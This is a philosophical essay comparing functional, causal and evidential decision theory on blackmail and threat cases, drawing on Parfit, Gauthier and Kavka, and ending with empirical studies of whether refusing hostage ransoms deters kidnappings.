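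The result is different when the demand is a large part of the threatened loss. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus case, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. Suppose the researcher predicts the trading agent's choice by running a conscious simulation of it, and the agent expects to pay. The agent is then equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Refusing has a 50% chance of saving the real agent $100 million and a 50% chance of costing it an extra $50 million, for an average gain of $25 million, so the agent should refuse even after taking full account of the virus. At even odds, refusing is better only when the threatened loss is less than twice the demand, so this argument gives someone who expects to pay no reason to refuse a demand that is small compared with the loss.

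Schwarz told dxu's readers that he was sure he was real, and he was equally sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. His confidence is reasonable if the blackmailer only thinks hard about his victims, because a description in someone's head doesn't read letters or wonder whether it is real. It is less obviously reasonable if the blackmailer runs a simulation detailed enough to be conscious.

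Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers. The first is that he knows he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. The stipulation is legitimate in a thought experiment, though it sets aside Neal's point that an accurate enough simulation might be conscious. Without the stipulation, seeing the bomb is evidence of being a simulation for someone who is set on taking Left. Real people like her almost never see the bomb, while their simulations always do, so if she even slightly suspects that simulations are conscious, she should think she is probably one.

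But someone may have misinformed her about the predictor, which would explain the bomb equally well, and in that case taking Left will kill her. If she values a life at $10 million, Left is worth the risk only if she thinks she is about 100,000 times as likely to be a simulation as to be a real person next to a real bomb, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence.

His second answer is that decision theorists generally assume a self-interested agent. If he were the simulation, he would care about his simulated self and not about the man outside, so he would have no reason to save that man $100. Whether this answer works depends on how selfish the agent is. If the woman with the messages expects to refuse, she thinks she is 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as real, and she needs odds of only 199 to 1 to justify refusing. She would therefore still refuse if she cared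 about the real woman's money a fifth as much as her own, but she would pay if she didn't care about it at all.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay, who favors an updateless theory similar to FDT, concedes this point. Such theories rank whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so an agent who follows one must be altruistic toward her copies. Human beings plausibly aren't like that. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. The first replied that this person could say she had made no such commitment and that, given her selfish values, it was now rational to take Right. The first commenter didn't know how to answer her, and the second agreed that taking Right would be rational for her.

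Even if the simulation argument worked, it wouldn't support everything that FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares have Fiona refuse when she knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly. She can know this only if she is the real Fiona, holding a real letter. The commenter who thinks you are almost certainly a simulation seems to recognize this limit. He or she would have you take Right if the predictor used a method other than simulation and you knew that she had predicted Right.

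## Parfit's island: is it rational to act on a disposition that was worth having?

Philosophers were arguing about mistaken threats more than thirty years before Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a case on a desert island, with no simulations or infallible predictor, in which one man threatens another because he has briefly forgotten what the other man is like.

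Parfit first separates threats from warnings. Suppose someone says he will do X unless you do Y. This is a warning if X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if X would be worse for both of you. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him, but he doesn't make a threat if he expects to lose by making it. The selective blackmailer behaves in much the same way. A threat-ignorer never gives in to a threat, however bad the result is for him.

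The two men on the island are transparent, so neither can deceive the other. At first, neither does what he believes will be worse for himself. Then one of them makes himself a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and it will explode unless he regularly dials a secret number, so the other man would gain nothing by killing him. By threatening to set off the bomb, he makes the other man his slave. He can demand anything that leaves the slave's life worth living.

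The slave can escape by making himself a threat-ignorer. The bomber will see the change and stop making threats that would only get him killed. Parfit assumes that the slave can do this only by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. He judges the change by what he calls the Self-interest Theory, on which it is rational to do whatever will be best for yourself. The change is rational by that standard because the slave will almost certainly be free, though there is a small risk that the bomber will make a new threat anyway.

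Then both men have bad luck. The bomber forgets for a moment that his former slave now ignores threats. He wants a coconut that the other man has just picked, and he repeats his usual threat to blow them both up. The threat-ignorer knows the bomber means it but still believes it is rational to ignore threats, so he keeps the coconut, and the bomber kills them both.

Parfit tells the story as the man who ignores the threat, and writes, "Is my act rational? It is not." He grants that the man isn't irrational, because the man is acting on a belief it was rational to acquire. But Parfit holds that it is irrational to ignore a threat when you know that doing so will be disastrous for you and better for no one. He therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

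### How like the letter is the coconut?

The threat-ignorer is in nearly the same position as a refuser who gets a blackmail letter by mistake. His disposition usually keeps threats away, and he knows that acting on it now will be ruinous.

His refusal is easier to defend than that of the woman in the one-off blackmail case. He changed himself on purpose, and the change caused the threats to stop, so even a CDT agent would have made it. The change also brought him some freedom before it led to his death, whereas she gains nothing from being a refuser.

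FDT's arithmetic also favors refusing more strongly here than in Schwarz's case, where the demand is only $1. A man who hands over coconuts under threat will soon be handing over everything else, so giving in means a life of toil that may be barely better than death. Even a forgetful bomber is therefore accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and a defender of FDT can't dismiss Parfit's case by saying that nobody predicts that well.

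### Gauthier is unmoved

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when you would gain by breaking them. His argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts from the fact that people avoid agreements with anyone they expect to cheat. If you can't hide your intentions well, you do better by being trustworthy, because others will then cooperate with you. Under the resulting theory, which Gauthier called constrained maximization, you keep mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise do whatever is best for yourself. Stephen Darwall points out that Gauthier took this to be the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely a useful one to believe.

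The general principle behind it is that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for you, and an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On the island, this principle makes it rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit (2001) reports in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved."

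Parfit thinks another of his examples shows how extreme Gauthier's principle is. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees this and realizes that threats are now useless. While waiting for the robber to leave, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them has no good effects, since the robber already knows what the drug does. But it results from a state that was worth being in, so on Gauthier's principle it is rational.

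FDT doesn't have this consequence. The robber is responding to the drug and to the man's refusal to open the safe. Nothing the robber does depends on what happens to the manuscripts, so if the man's decision procedure output "burn them", the man would lose them and gain nothing. Under FDT, an act that comes from a useful disposition is rational only if other things depend on the procedure's output in a way that makes that output worth having. FDT therefore avoids the strangest of Parfit's counterexamples, but not the coconut case, because the bomber's threats did depend on how the other man would respond to them.

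### Better off than without the policy

Gauthier later retreated. Parfit distinguishes three principles that he might hold:

- **A.** It is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better.
- **B.** It is rational to act on it if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better.
- **C.** It is rational to act on it if you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better.

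Gauthier moved from A to B. B no longer requires the threat-ignorer to die, because he learns from the bomber's last threat that changing himself was a mistake. Parfit then alters the story so that the disposition once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. B still implies that he should keep the coconut, since acquiring the disposition did make his life go better. Parfit sees no reason why a man should die for a disposition merely because it once saved him.

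FDT does better than B here. Once the rescuers have landed, the man would lose only a coconut by giving in, but would lose a free life by refusing. Under FDT, he should hand over the coconut unless the bomber hardly ever forgets who he is dealing with.

C also avoids the absurd result, but Parfit argues that it would ruin Gauthier's defense of promises. Trustworthiness is useful while you are negotiating an agreement, but when it is time to keep the agreement and you could secretly break it, you would be better off not being trustworthy.

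Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, offers a test close to B. He begins with two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The first offers to help with his neighbor's harvest later if the neighbor helps with his now, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. If he always does what is best for him from then on, he won't return the favor. The neighbor knows this, so they both harvest alone and do worse than if they had helped each other.

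To avoid this, Gauthier says the farmer should honor his assurance if he expects to end up better off than if he had never given one. If he would end up worse off, the assurance was foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him. The commitment needn't have been the best available. If he offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, he should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to him.

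This test has surprising results even when no one makes a threat. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a wealthy scholar who is good at judging people's intentions will give you $1 million at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thinks drinking it would be irrational, but Gauthier thinks you should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

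Suppose a refuser receives a mistaken threat in Mechanical Blackmail. If she follows her policy, she loses $1,000,000. If she had never adopted it, the blackmailer would still have threatened her, and she would have paid him $1,000. Refusing therefore leaves her $999,000 worse off than if she had never been a refuser, so the policy fails Gauthier's test and she should pay.

Gauthier doesn't discuss blackmail letters or transparent boxes, but if we treat a disposition as a policy the agent has adopted, his test can be applied to most of the cases in the dispute over FDT:

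| Case | Result of acting on the disposition | Result of never having had it | What to do on Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Neither | Drink it |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | Alive and $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert | Pay the driver |
| Transparent boxes, both full | $1,000,000 | Probably $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
| A lost coin bet with a predictor | $1 poorer | No loss | Keep the dollar |
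| Bomb | Death | $100 poorer | Take Right |
| A mistaken threat | $1,000,000 poorer | $1,000 poorer | Pay the blackmailer |

Under FDT, the agent should act on the disposition in all six cases, if the predictors are reliable enough and model her reasoning. Gauthier's test supports this only in the first three, where she has already received what the disposition was meant to get her. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, by contrast, the hitchhiker should keep his money. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay the driver and that the woman should pay the blackmailer, and Gauthier's test gives them a principled way to hold both views.

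Gauthier acknowledges that the test has a drawback. Suppose the farmer knows that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. On average the exchange is worth 6.4, so he would like to give a firm assurance. But if he is unlucky, honoring it will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so under the test he is no longer bound by it. The neighbor foresees this. He would get 10 from an exchange with a farmer who was sure to return his help, but only 8 on average with one who might not, and he gets 9 by harvesting alone. So he doesn't help, and the farmer gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

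A target who follows Gauthier's test has the same problem. Against Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible blackmailer, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. But she would pay if a letter came, so she isn't a refuser. The blackmailer sees this and writes to her, and she loses $1,000.

Gauthier had earlier avoided this by letting the agent's original calculation settle what she does later. If making the commitment was reasonable at the time, and things have turned out in one of the ways she allowed for, she carries it out. On that view she would refuse, as she does under FDT. He gave up this view because a person whose commitment has failed has since learned that it made her life go worse, and she ignores this if she carries it out anyway.

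A policy can still pass the test if it has brought enough other benefits. Suppose that being a refuser has already spared the woman 1,000 demands of $1,000 each, and then a letter comes by mistake. If she refuses, she loses $1,000,000. Without her policy she would have paid $1,001,000 in all, including $1,000 for this demand, so by this test she should refuse. Parfit's rescue party is again a problem for Gauthier here. The woman keeps what she has saved whether or not she pays this blackmailer, and if she will never face another, it is hard to see why her past savings are a reason to lose $1,000,000 now.

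### When a deterrent fails

The blackmailer can face the same difficulty too. If his threat fails and he hasn't bound himself to carry it out, he must decide whether to do so even though it would leave him worse off. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) examines this problem in the case of nuclear war. A superpower can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably detect a bluff. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

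Kavka argues that it can be right for the superpower to form the intention to retaliate, even though acting on it would be wrong. Most intentions matter because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, nobody has to act on it. Someone who forms one may have no desire to carry it out.

The same is true of a refuser. She resolves to refuse so that nobody will threaten her, and she may dread having to do it. Kavka's paradoxes are about morality, but he gives a similar example about self-interest. A small country deters invasion by being disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. If it is invaded anyway, it is in much the same position as Parfit's threat-ignorer.

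Suppose that the rival's attack and the superpower's retaliation would do equal harm, that the superpower's leaders care equally about everyone, and that the rival will certainly attack unless it foresees retaliation. If deterrence fails less than half the time, retaliating is the better policy, because a less than 50% chance of two disasters is better on average than one disaster for certain. FDT would therefore have the leaders retaliate after an attack, although by then it would only double the harm. Defenders could reply that this is horrifying because of the innocent victims, whereas Fiona's refusal harms only herself and an extortionist. That difference affects how bad the loss is, but it doesn't explain why the leaders should accept the loss once deterrence has failed.

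Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, distinguishes two camps in this debate. Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis held that whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out are logically independent questions. Gauthier and Dworkin held that if making the threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

By 1994 Gauthier had left the second camp. He imagines two neighbors who share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, so the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat doesn't work and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. If he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. The threat therefore fails the test, as most threats do. Gauthier concluded that his earlier defense of deterrence was mistaken. He allowed that a policy of making threats could pass if it brought enough benefits overall,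 but not if it included what he called an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would be disastrous for the person making it if it didn't work. A refuser who will only ever meet one blackmailer, and who risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, is relying on something very similar to an apocalyptic threat.

Kavka and Gauthier agree that a rational agent can't sincerely intend to do something she knows she will have conclusive reason not to do. Kavka infers that a rational and good leader could form the intention to retaliate only by corrupting himself, perhaps through reeducation. Otherwise he would have to hand the decision to someone more vengeful or to a machine. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail chose a machine, but Fiona has nothing like that and has to refuse the blackmail herself.

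### Bound, or merely disposed?

Fiona has no way of binding herself. Schwarz describes binding as turning your future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out your plan, so you don't decide anything when the time comes. He is somewhat sympathetic to the view that ideally rational agents would be able to do this. They might then take only one box in Newcomb's problem, although he thinks nobody could rationally decide to.

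Schwarz can therefore accept that a rational woman might refuse to pay a blackmailer, provided she bound herself to refuse before he made his prediction. In that case her only decision was to bind herself, and it was a good one. In his view, FDT and similar theories go further by having agents deliberately choose whatever it would have been wise to bind themselves to do. Fiona does this when she reads the letter, considers paying and decides against it.

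Parfit's threat-ignorer decides too, because he acts on his belief that refusing is rational. Parfit also considers a version in which the disposition is so strong that the man can't bring himself to hand over the coconut. Parfit thinks the refusal is still irrational, since only the man's own desires and dispositions prevent him from acting differently. Schwarz might say that such a man is bound and decides nothing. The two would then disagree about whether there is an act to criticize, but neither would call the refusal a rational choice.

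Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes the disposition from the act without mentioning binding. If a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would pay him $100, it is better not to be someone who would pay. But once the predictor is blackmailing you, the rational act is to pay the $100 and avoid ruin. If the world rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally, they will end up better off. He says that defenders of FDT can't just point to those rewards, because their opponents already accept that the disposition is useful. They need an argument that acting on a useful disposition is always rational.

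One such argument is that you can't have the useful disposition without the act. A refuser is someone who would refuse if a blackmail letter came. If a woman pays when she gets one, she was never a refuser, and an accurate blackmailer would have noticed that.

Parfit's reply to a similar argument by Gauthier works here too. Gauthier had said that people who accept a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the disposition brings the benefits, while the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects." You can accept that a disposition will sometimes make you act badly and still think it worth having, just as you can take a medicine that you know may make you sick, even though the sickness does you no good. Likewise, a refuser may have been unable to get the benefits of her disposition without the risk of being sent a letter in error, but refusing when she gets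 one can still be a mistake.

### Does it matter that Carl would sign?

Carl, the CDT agent, would pay to bind himself to refuse, and defenders of FDT might count this in favor of refusing. Gauthier made a similar argument when he used the Self-interest Theory to support his own theory, and Parfit reports an objection to it by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The objection also applies to FDT. Carl's wish to bind himself doesn't show that refusing is rational, whether or not CDT is true. If CDT is true, then FDT is false, because they disagree about what to do with the letter. If CDT is false, its approval of refusers is no evidence for FDT.

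Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they are using Carl's wish as evidence against CDT. Parfit thinks a theory's followers can be better off abandoning it without that being an objection to the theory, because a true theory can be a bad one to believe. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody can act rationally without being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. You would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

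The demon is an imperfect parallel to the blackmailer because it rewards people for what they believe about rationality, whereas the blackmailer cares only whether they would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the demon as unfair, since in a fair problem the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves and not on which theory produced the behavior. They can then say that a correct theory may do badly when someone rewards false beliefs, but not when people respond only to what its followers would do. The coconut story is harder to exclude. Parfit does assume that the slave must change his beliefs to change how he acts, but the bomber cares only whether his threats will work.

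To persuade FDT's defenders, a critic would have to explain why the outcome of one threat should settle what it is rational to do, when the blackmailer was responding to how his target would behave if threatened. Saying that the target loses $1,000,000 isn't enough, because they already accept that. Critics agree that it would be good to be a refuser, but if Kavka and Gauthier are right about intentions, a clear-headed woman who thinks she ought to pay can't simply resolve to refuse. She would need a contract, a drug, or a false belief about what is rational, while a follower of FDT needs none of these. Parfit could reply that FDT isn't true just because it is convenient to believe.

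To persuade the critics, FDT's defenders would have to explain why a woman who has already received the letter should still be guided by a calculation that includes cases in which it never came. Gauthier is probably the hardest opponent to answer, because he shares so much of their view. He judges ways of deliberating by how well they make your life go, including through what they lead other people to do, and he thinks you should drink the toxin. Yet he came to believe that you shouldn't carry out a commitment once you know it has left you worse off than if you had never made it. Defenders can object that people who follow this rule pay $1,000 when they could have had an expected loss of $900. Gauthier would grant this, but he thinks no account of rational choice can have you do best from the standpoint of every moment in your life, and that someone who learns her commitment has failed should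 judge it by what she knows now.

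## Choosing a rule before any blackmailer appears: do refusers do better overall?

Gauthier judges a commitment after it has failed, but someone who designs an agent has to choose its rule before any threat has been made. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants her agent to get as much utility as possible over its whole life. She can therefore count the blackmail letters a rule would prevent as well as the losses it would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly ask which theory we should want a beloved daughter to follow. They think everyone should be pleased to hear that she follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want out of life. They add that if some other theory were correct, loving parents would have to hide the textbooks in case she learned it and did worse.

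### Two ways of keeping score

Among people who have received a threat, payers always do better than refusers, because the demand is smaller than the threatened loss. Refusers can do better when the comparison includes everyone the blackmailer considered, even those he left alone, if he threatens few enough refusers. The table shows both comparisons for blackmailers who demand $1,000 and threaten every payer.

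| Blackmailer | Payer's loss after a letter | Refuser's loss after a letter | Average loss of all payers | Average loss of all refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's: writes to 1 refuser in 1,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Mechanical Blackmail: writes to 9 refusers in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900 |
| A less accurate version: writes to 20 refusers in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
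| Indiscriminate: writes to every refuser | $1,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Schwarz prefers the first comparison, but he agrees that it makes sense to credit refusers with avoiding letters that never came, as long as their own disposition deterred the blackmailer.

The engineer has good reason to use the averages, because she can't know in advance whether her agent will get a mistaken threat. Suppose she expects it to attract 50 blackmailers like the one in Mechanical Blackmail. A payer would lose $50,000 over its life, while a refuser would lose $45,000 on average. But the refuser would have about a 96% chance of losing nothing and a 4% chance of losing $1,000,000 or more, so an engineer who couldn't afford to lose a million dollars might sensibly build the payer.

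She might also care how most of her agents do. Refusers lose twice as much as payers on average to the less accurate blackmailer, so an FDT agent pays him. Yet 99.8% of refusers never hear from him, and they do better than every payer. If she wanted as many of her agents as possible to do better, she would build refusers, even though FDT recommends paying.

Your hopes also depend on what you know. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says he would hope that the beloved daughter took only one of the boxes filled by a long-dead predictor if he couldn't see inside them, but both if he could see inside and she couldn't. Similarly, a parent who saw a blackmail letter in their daughter's hand would hope that she was about to pay.

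An engineer who followed CDT would also build an agent that refuses the woman's blackmailer, so choosing to build one supports FDT no more than Carl's wish to bind himself does. MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess agents and rules as well as acts, which he calls Global CDT. The best agent to build may then be a refuser, even though the best act after a letter arrives is to pay. He compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. He also doubts that any of the three theories would be the best rule to install, because their calculations are too long for a human brain to do at every moment.

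Schwarz points out that the engineer asks what would follow from one agent's disposition, while an FDT agent asks what would follow if FDT had a different output wherever anyone used it. In a case he calls Procreation, you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT's output were "don't", you would probably never have been born, so if you follow FDT, you have the child. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is happier.

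Heighn replied that the two agents face different problems, because only the FDT agent's father followed the same theory as his child. He argued that if every father had done so, FDT agents would live miserably and CDT agents wouldn't exist. That would matter to an engineer designing a whole family line, but someone building a single agent can't change what its father did. Likewise, if a blackmailer judges a new agent by how thousands of older agents behaved, building it to refuse won't keep him away.

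### Fair problems

The averages also depend on which problems the agent meets. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes FDT's followers by giving them only bad options, and notes that an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent in such a world. A commenter on his post replied that no theory could solve this problem, so it hardly counts against FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory wins everywhere. Someone who always picked the alphabetically first option would usually do badly, but very well if a predictor rewarded exactly that rule. So they claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. Carl faces a fair problem if a blackmailer writes to him because he would pay, but an unfair one if a predictor scans his brain and fines him for following CDT.

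Yudkowsky and Soares haven't been able to think of a fair problem in which FDT loses, but they also can't define fairness precisely. They describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes any player who does the same as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, though Carl and Eve might win. The punishment depends only on what each player does, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. To make the comparison fair, Carl should play against a copy of himself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

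Schwarz thinks the original disagreement is hidden in the words "depends on". A causal decision theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Carl could say the same about blackmail, since his loss depends on whether the program is already running as well as on whether he pays. If "depends on" refers to evidence instead, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

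In 2022 Schwarz described a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which one-boxers do worse. You can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she found that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and left it empty if she found that you would take only the opaque box. Everyone, including FDT agents, takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, while people who would take both get $1,001,000.

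Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a similar case, in which a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they exclude it as unfair. Schwarz replies that the two problems look completely analogous, since the mind reader in each rewards people for a disposition.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the demon responds to what you would do in that problem, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge she responds to what you would do in a different one. So Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude Newcomb's Revenge without assuming that FDT is true. This helps them if they want to know which theory best solves the problem an agent faces, but it doesn't help the engineer, whose agent will lose just as much money whether or not the problem is fair.

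She needs to know how common such problems are. Suppose her agent will face each problem once, with demons who never make mistakes. A one-boxer would get $1,001,000 in total and a two-boxer $1,002,000. One-boxers would do better if Newcomb's problem were even slightly more common. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that it is much more common, because people constantly judge our characters before deciding whether to trust us, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that this may depend on treating people as if they cared only about things like money and prison years. People also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers, so many everyday choices may not be Newcomb problems.

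Situations like Newcomb's Revenge can arise without a demon. A hospital, for example, might decide in advance whether it would pay a ransom if someone encrypted its records. A policy of refusing might deter some attackers, but patients might prefer a hospital that would pay to get their records back. Those patients would be rewarding that hospital for what it would do in a different situation. With the figures from Mechanical Blackmail, refusing saves an average of only $100 per potential blackmailer, so paying would be the better policy if refusing lost the hospital more than $100 of business for each one.

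### Choosing a measure

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, has argued that there is no agreed way to measure which theory does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory. Heighn disagreed and said XOR Blackmail could be used to decide between EDT and its rivals. He proposed having 1,000 people play it, half of them with termites, to see which theory did best.

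His experiment actually supports Oesterheld. Suppose all 1,000 players would pay. The 500 with sound houses get letters and lose $1,000 each, while the 500 with termites get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each. If all 1,000 would refuse, the 500 with sound houses lose nothing, and the 500 with termites get letters and lose $1,000,000 each. Payers lose $500,000 more in total, as Heighn expected. But the experiment doesn't settle whether to count all the players or only those who received letters, and someone who favors EDT could count only the recipients. Among them, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

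In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski proposes scoring a policy by its expected utility according to the probabilities that held at the start of the problem. MacAskill objects that if you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, this would have you choose avocado even after tasting both and finding that you prefer hummus. Demski replies that a policy can depend on what you learn. "Choose whichever I turn out to prefer" has higher expected utility at the start than "choose avocado whatever happens".

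That answers the sandwich objection, but it still matters where the problem starts. Demski thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents on the whole process. On that view, the blackmail problem starts when the blackmailer is deciding whom to threaten, and refusers can do better. Schwarz thinks it is generally irrelevant how the target got into her situation. On that view, the problem starts with the letter, and payers do better. Both measures are already clear, so making them more precise won't end the dispute.

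James, the commenter who wanted thought experiments written as computer code, compared them to the tests programmers run on software. In his scheme, a theory passes a test if its strategy gets the highest score, and he claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz answered that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and he thought FDT failed every test in his own post.

Simulations face the same difficulty. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly with other theories and argues that we should adopt whichever maximizes expected utility most effectively, which is close to the engineer's standard. But the programmer has to decide which problems the agents meet and how often, so the results can't show how FDT would do with a different mix of problems.

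### A proud agent who follows CDT

The engineer may not need FDT to get an agent that refuses blackmail. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about more than money. If Donald is too proud to submit, he will refuse even under CDT, so a blackmailer who knows him has no reason to threaten him. This is partly Schwarz's answer to the idea that evolution should have favored people who refuse. Evolution could have produced such people by making them proud, without changing how they choose between outcomes.

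Suppose the engineer makes her agent so proud that giving in to a blackmailer feels as bad as losing $250,000. If it faces the woman's blackmailer, paying the $1,000 would be as bad for it as losing $251,000, while refusing would lose it $200,000, so it refuses. Like an FDT agent, it rarely gets a letter, and it loses $200,000 when it does. The two agents lose the same amount of money on average, so their average financial losses can't be evidence for FDT over CDT combined with pride.

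The proud agent and an FDT agent behave differently against other blackmailers. The proud agent pays in Mechanical Blackmail, because it would rather hurt its pride than lose $1,000,000. It refuses to pay $1,000 to an indiscriminate blackmailer who threatens a $200,000 loss, whereas an FDT agent would pay because refusing would not prevent the threat. The proud agent decides by how much it stands to lose, while an FDT agent also considers how likely the blackmailer is to threaten refusers. The engineer could reduce the difference by making her agent proud only toward blackmailers who picked it out as likely to pay, but she would then be building much of FDT's calculation into what the agent wants.

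Heighn objected that Schwarz was changing the problem instead of solving it. He wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov by defining the opening position as a win. Heighn also complained that Schwarz needed a separate adjustment for each case. Donald has to be proud, and a prisoner deciding whether to testify against her clone has to care about the clone's sentence as much as her own. James thought this blurred the distinction between goals and strategies, leaving no standard for judging a decision theory.

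Schwarz brings in pride to show that someone can want to build refusers without accepting FDT, and Heighn's objection doesn't refute that. The objection would succeed if Schwarz were using pride to explain what a purely selfish target should do, but he already says that she should pay. Schwarz also admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He doesn't think this matters much in practice, because such a situation almost never arises in a world like ours.

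James is right that the engineer needs a standard that doesn't change with the agent's desires. If she scored each agent by how well it satisfied its own desires, she could get a perfect score by building one that wanted nothing. She has to measure success in something like money. By that measure, a proud agent that gets a mistaken threat loses just as much as Fiona would, though it prefers that loss to giving in.

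### Do kidnappers spare people whose governments refuse to pay?

The case for building refusers depends on blackmailers threatening them much less often. Some governments make a similar assumption when they refuse to pay ransom for hostages. They expect to face many kidnappers, so even under CDT they could have reason to refuse one to deter others. Their experience can therefore help us judge whether real extortionists threaten refusers less often, but not what someone should do about a single mistaken threat.

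Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to a hostage crisis in Khartoum in March 1973. The kidnappers demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the kidnappers murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official. Jenkins began studying hostage-taking in the 1970s and found little evidence then or later that the policy had reduced kidnappings of Americans.

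*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the policy institute New America, uses public records of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. Of these, 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. The United States and Britain officially refuse to make concessions, while France and Italy have a reputation for paying. New America found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. But the totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were in dangerous places, so Americans might have topped the list even if they were safer than other Westerners in the same area.

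Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found more support for refusing. They compared three groups of countries (the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for making concessions), using a statistical model to look for changes in the underlying rate of kidnappings. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

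The two findings are compatible, because Americans could be the most frequent victims and still have been kidnapped less often than if their government had paid. But nobody can observe how many Americans would have been kidnapped in that case, and Jenkins thinks other circumstances could have affected the estimate. For example, some al-Qaeda kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

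Even an 87% increase is small compared with the difference in the blackmail cases. It would make kidnappers less than twice as likely to seize citizens of a country that pays, while the woman's blackmailer is 1,000 times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. By the break-even formula, an 87% increase would justify refusing only if refusing did less than about twice as much harm as conceding.

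Refusing to pay ransoms seems to leave more hostages dead or captive, even if it reduces kidnappings. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Suppose these groups seized 100 people from a country that refused to pay and 187 from a similar country that paid. About 75 of the first country's hostages would die or remain captive at the American rate, compared with about 36 of the second's at the European rate. Refusing would leave fewer people dead or captive only if kidnappers seized almost four times as many people from the paying country.

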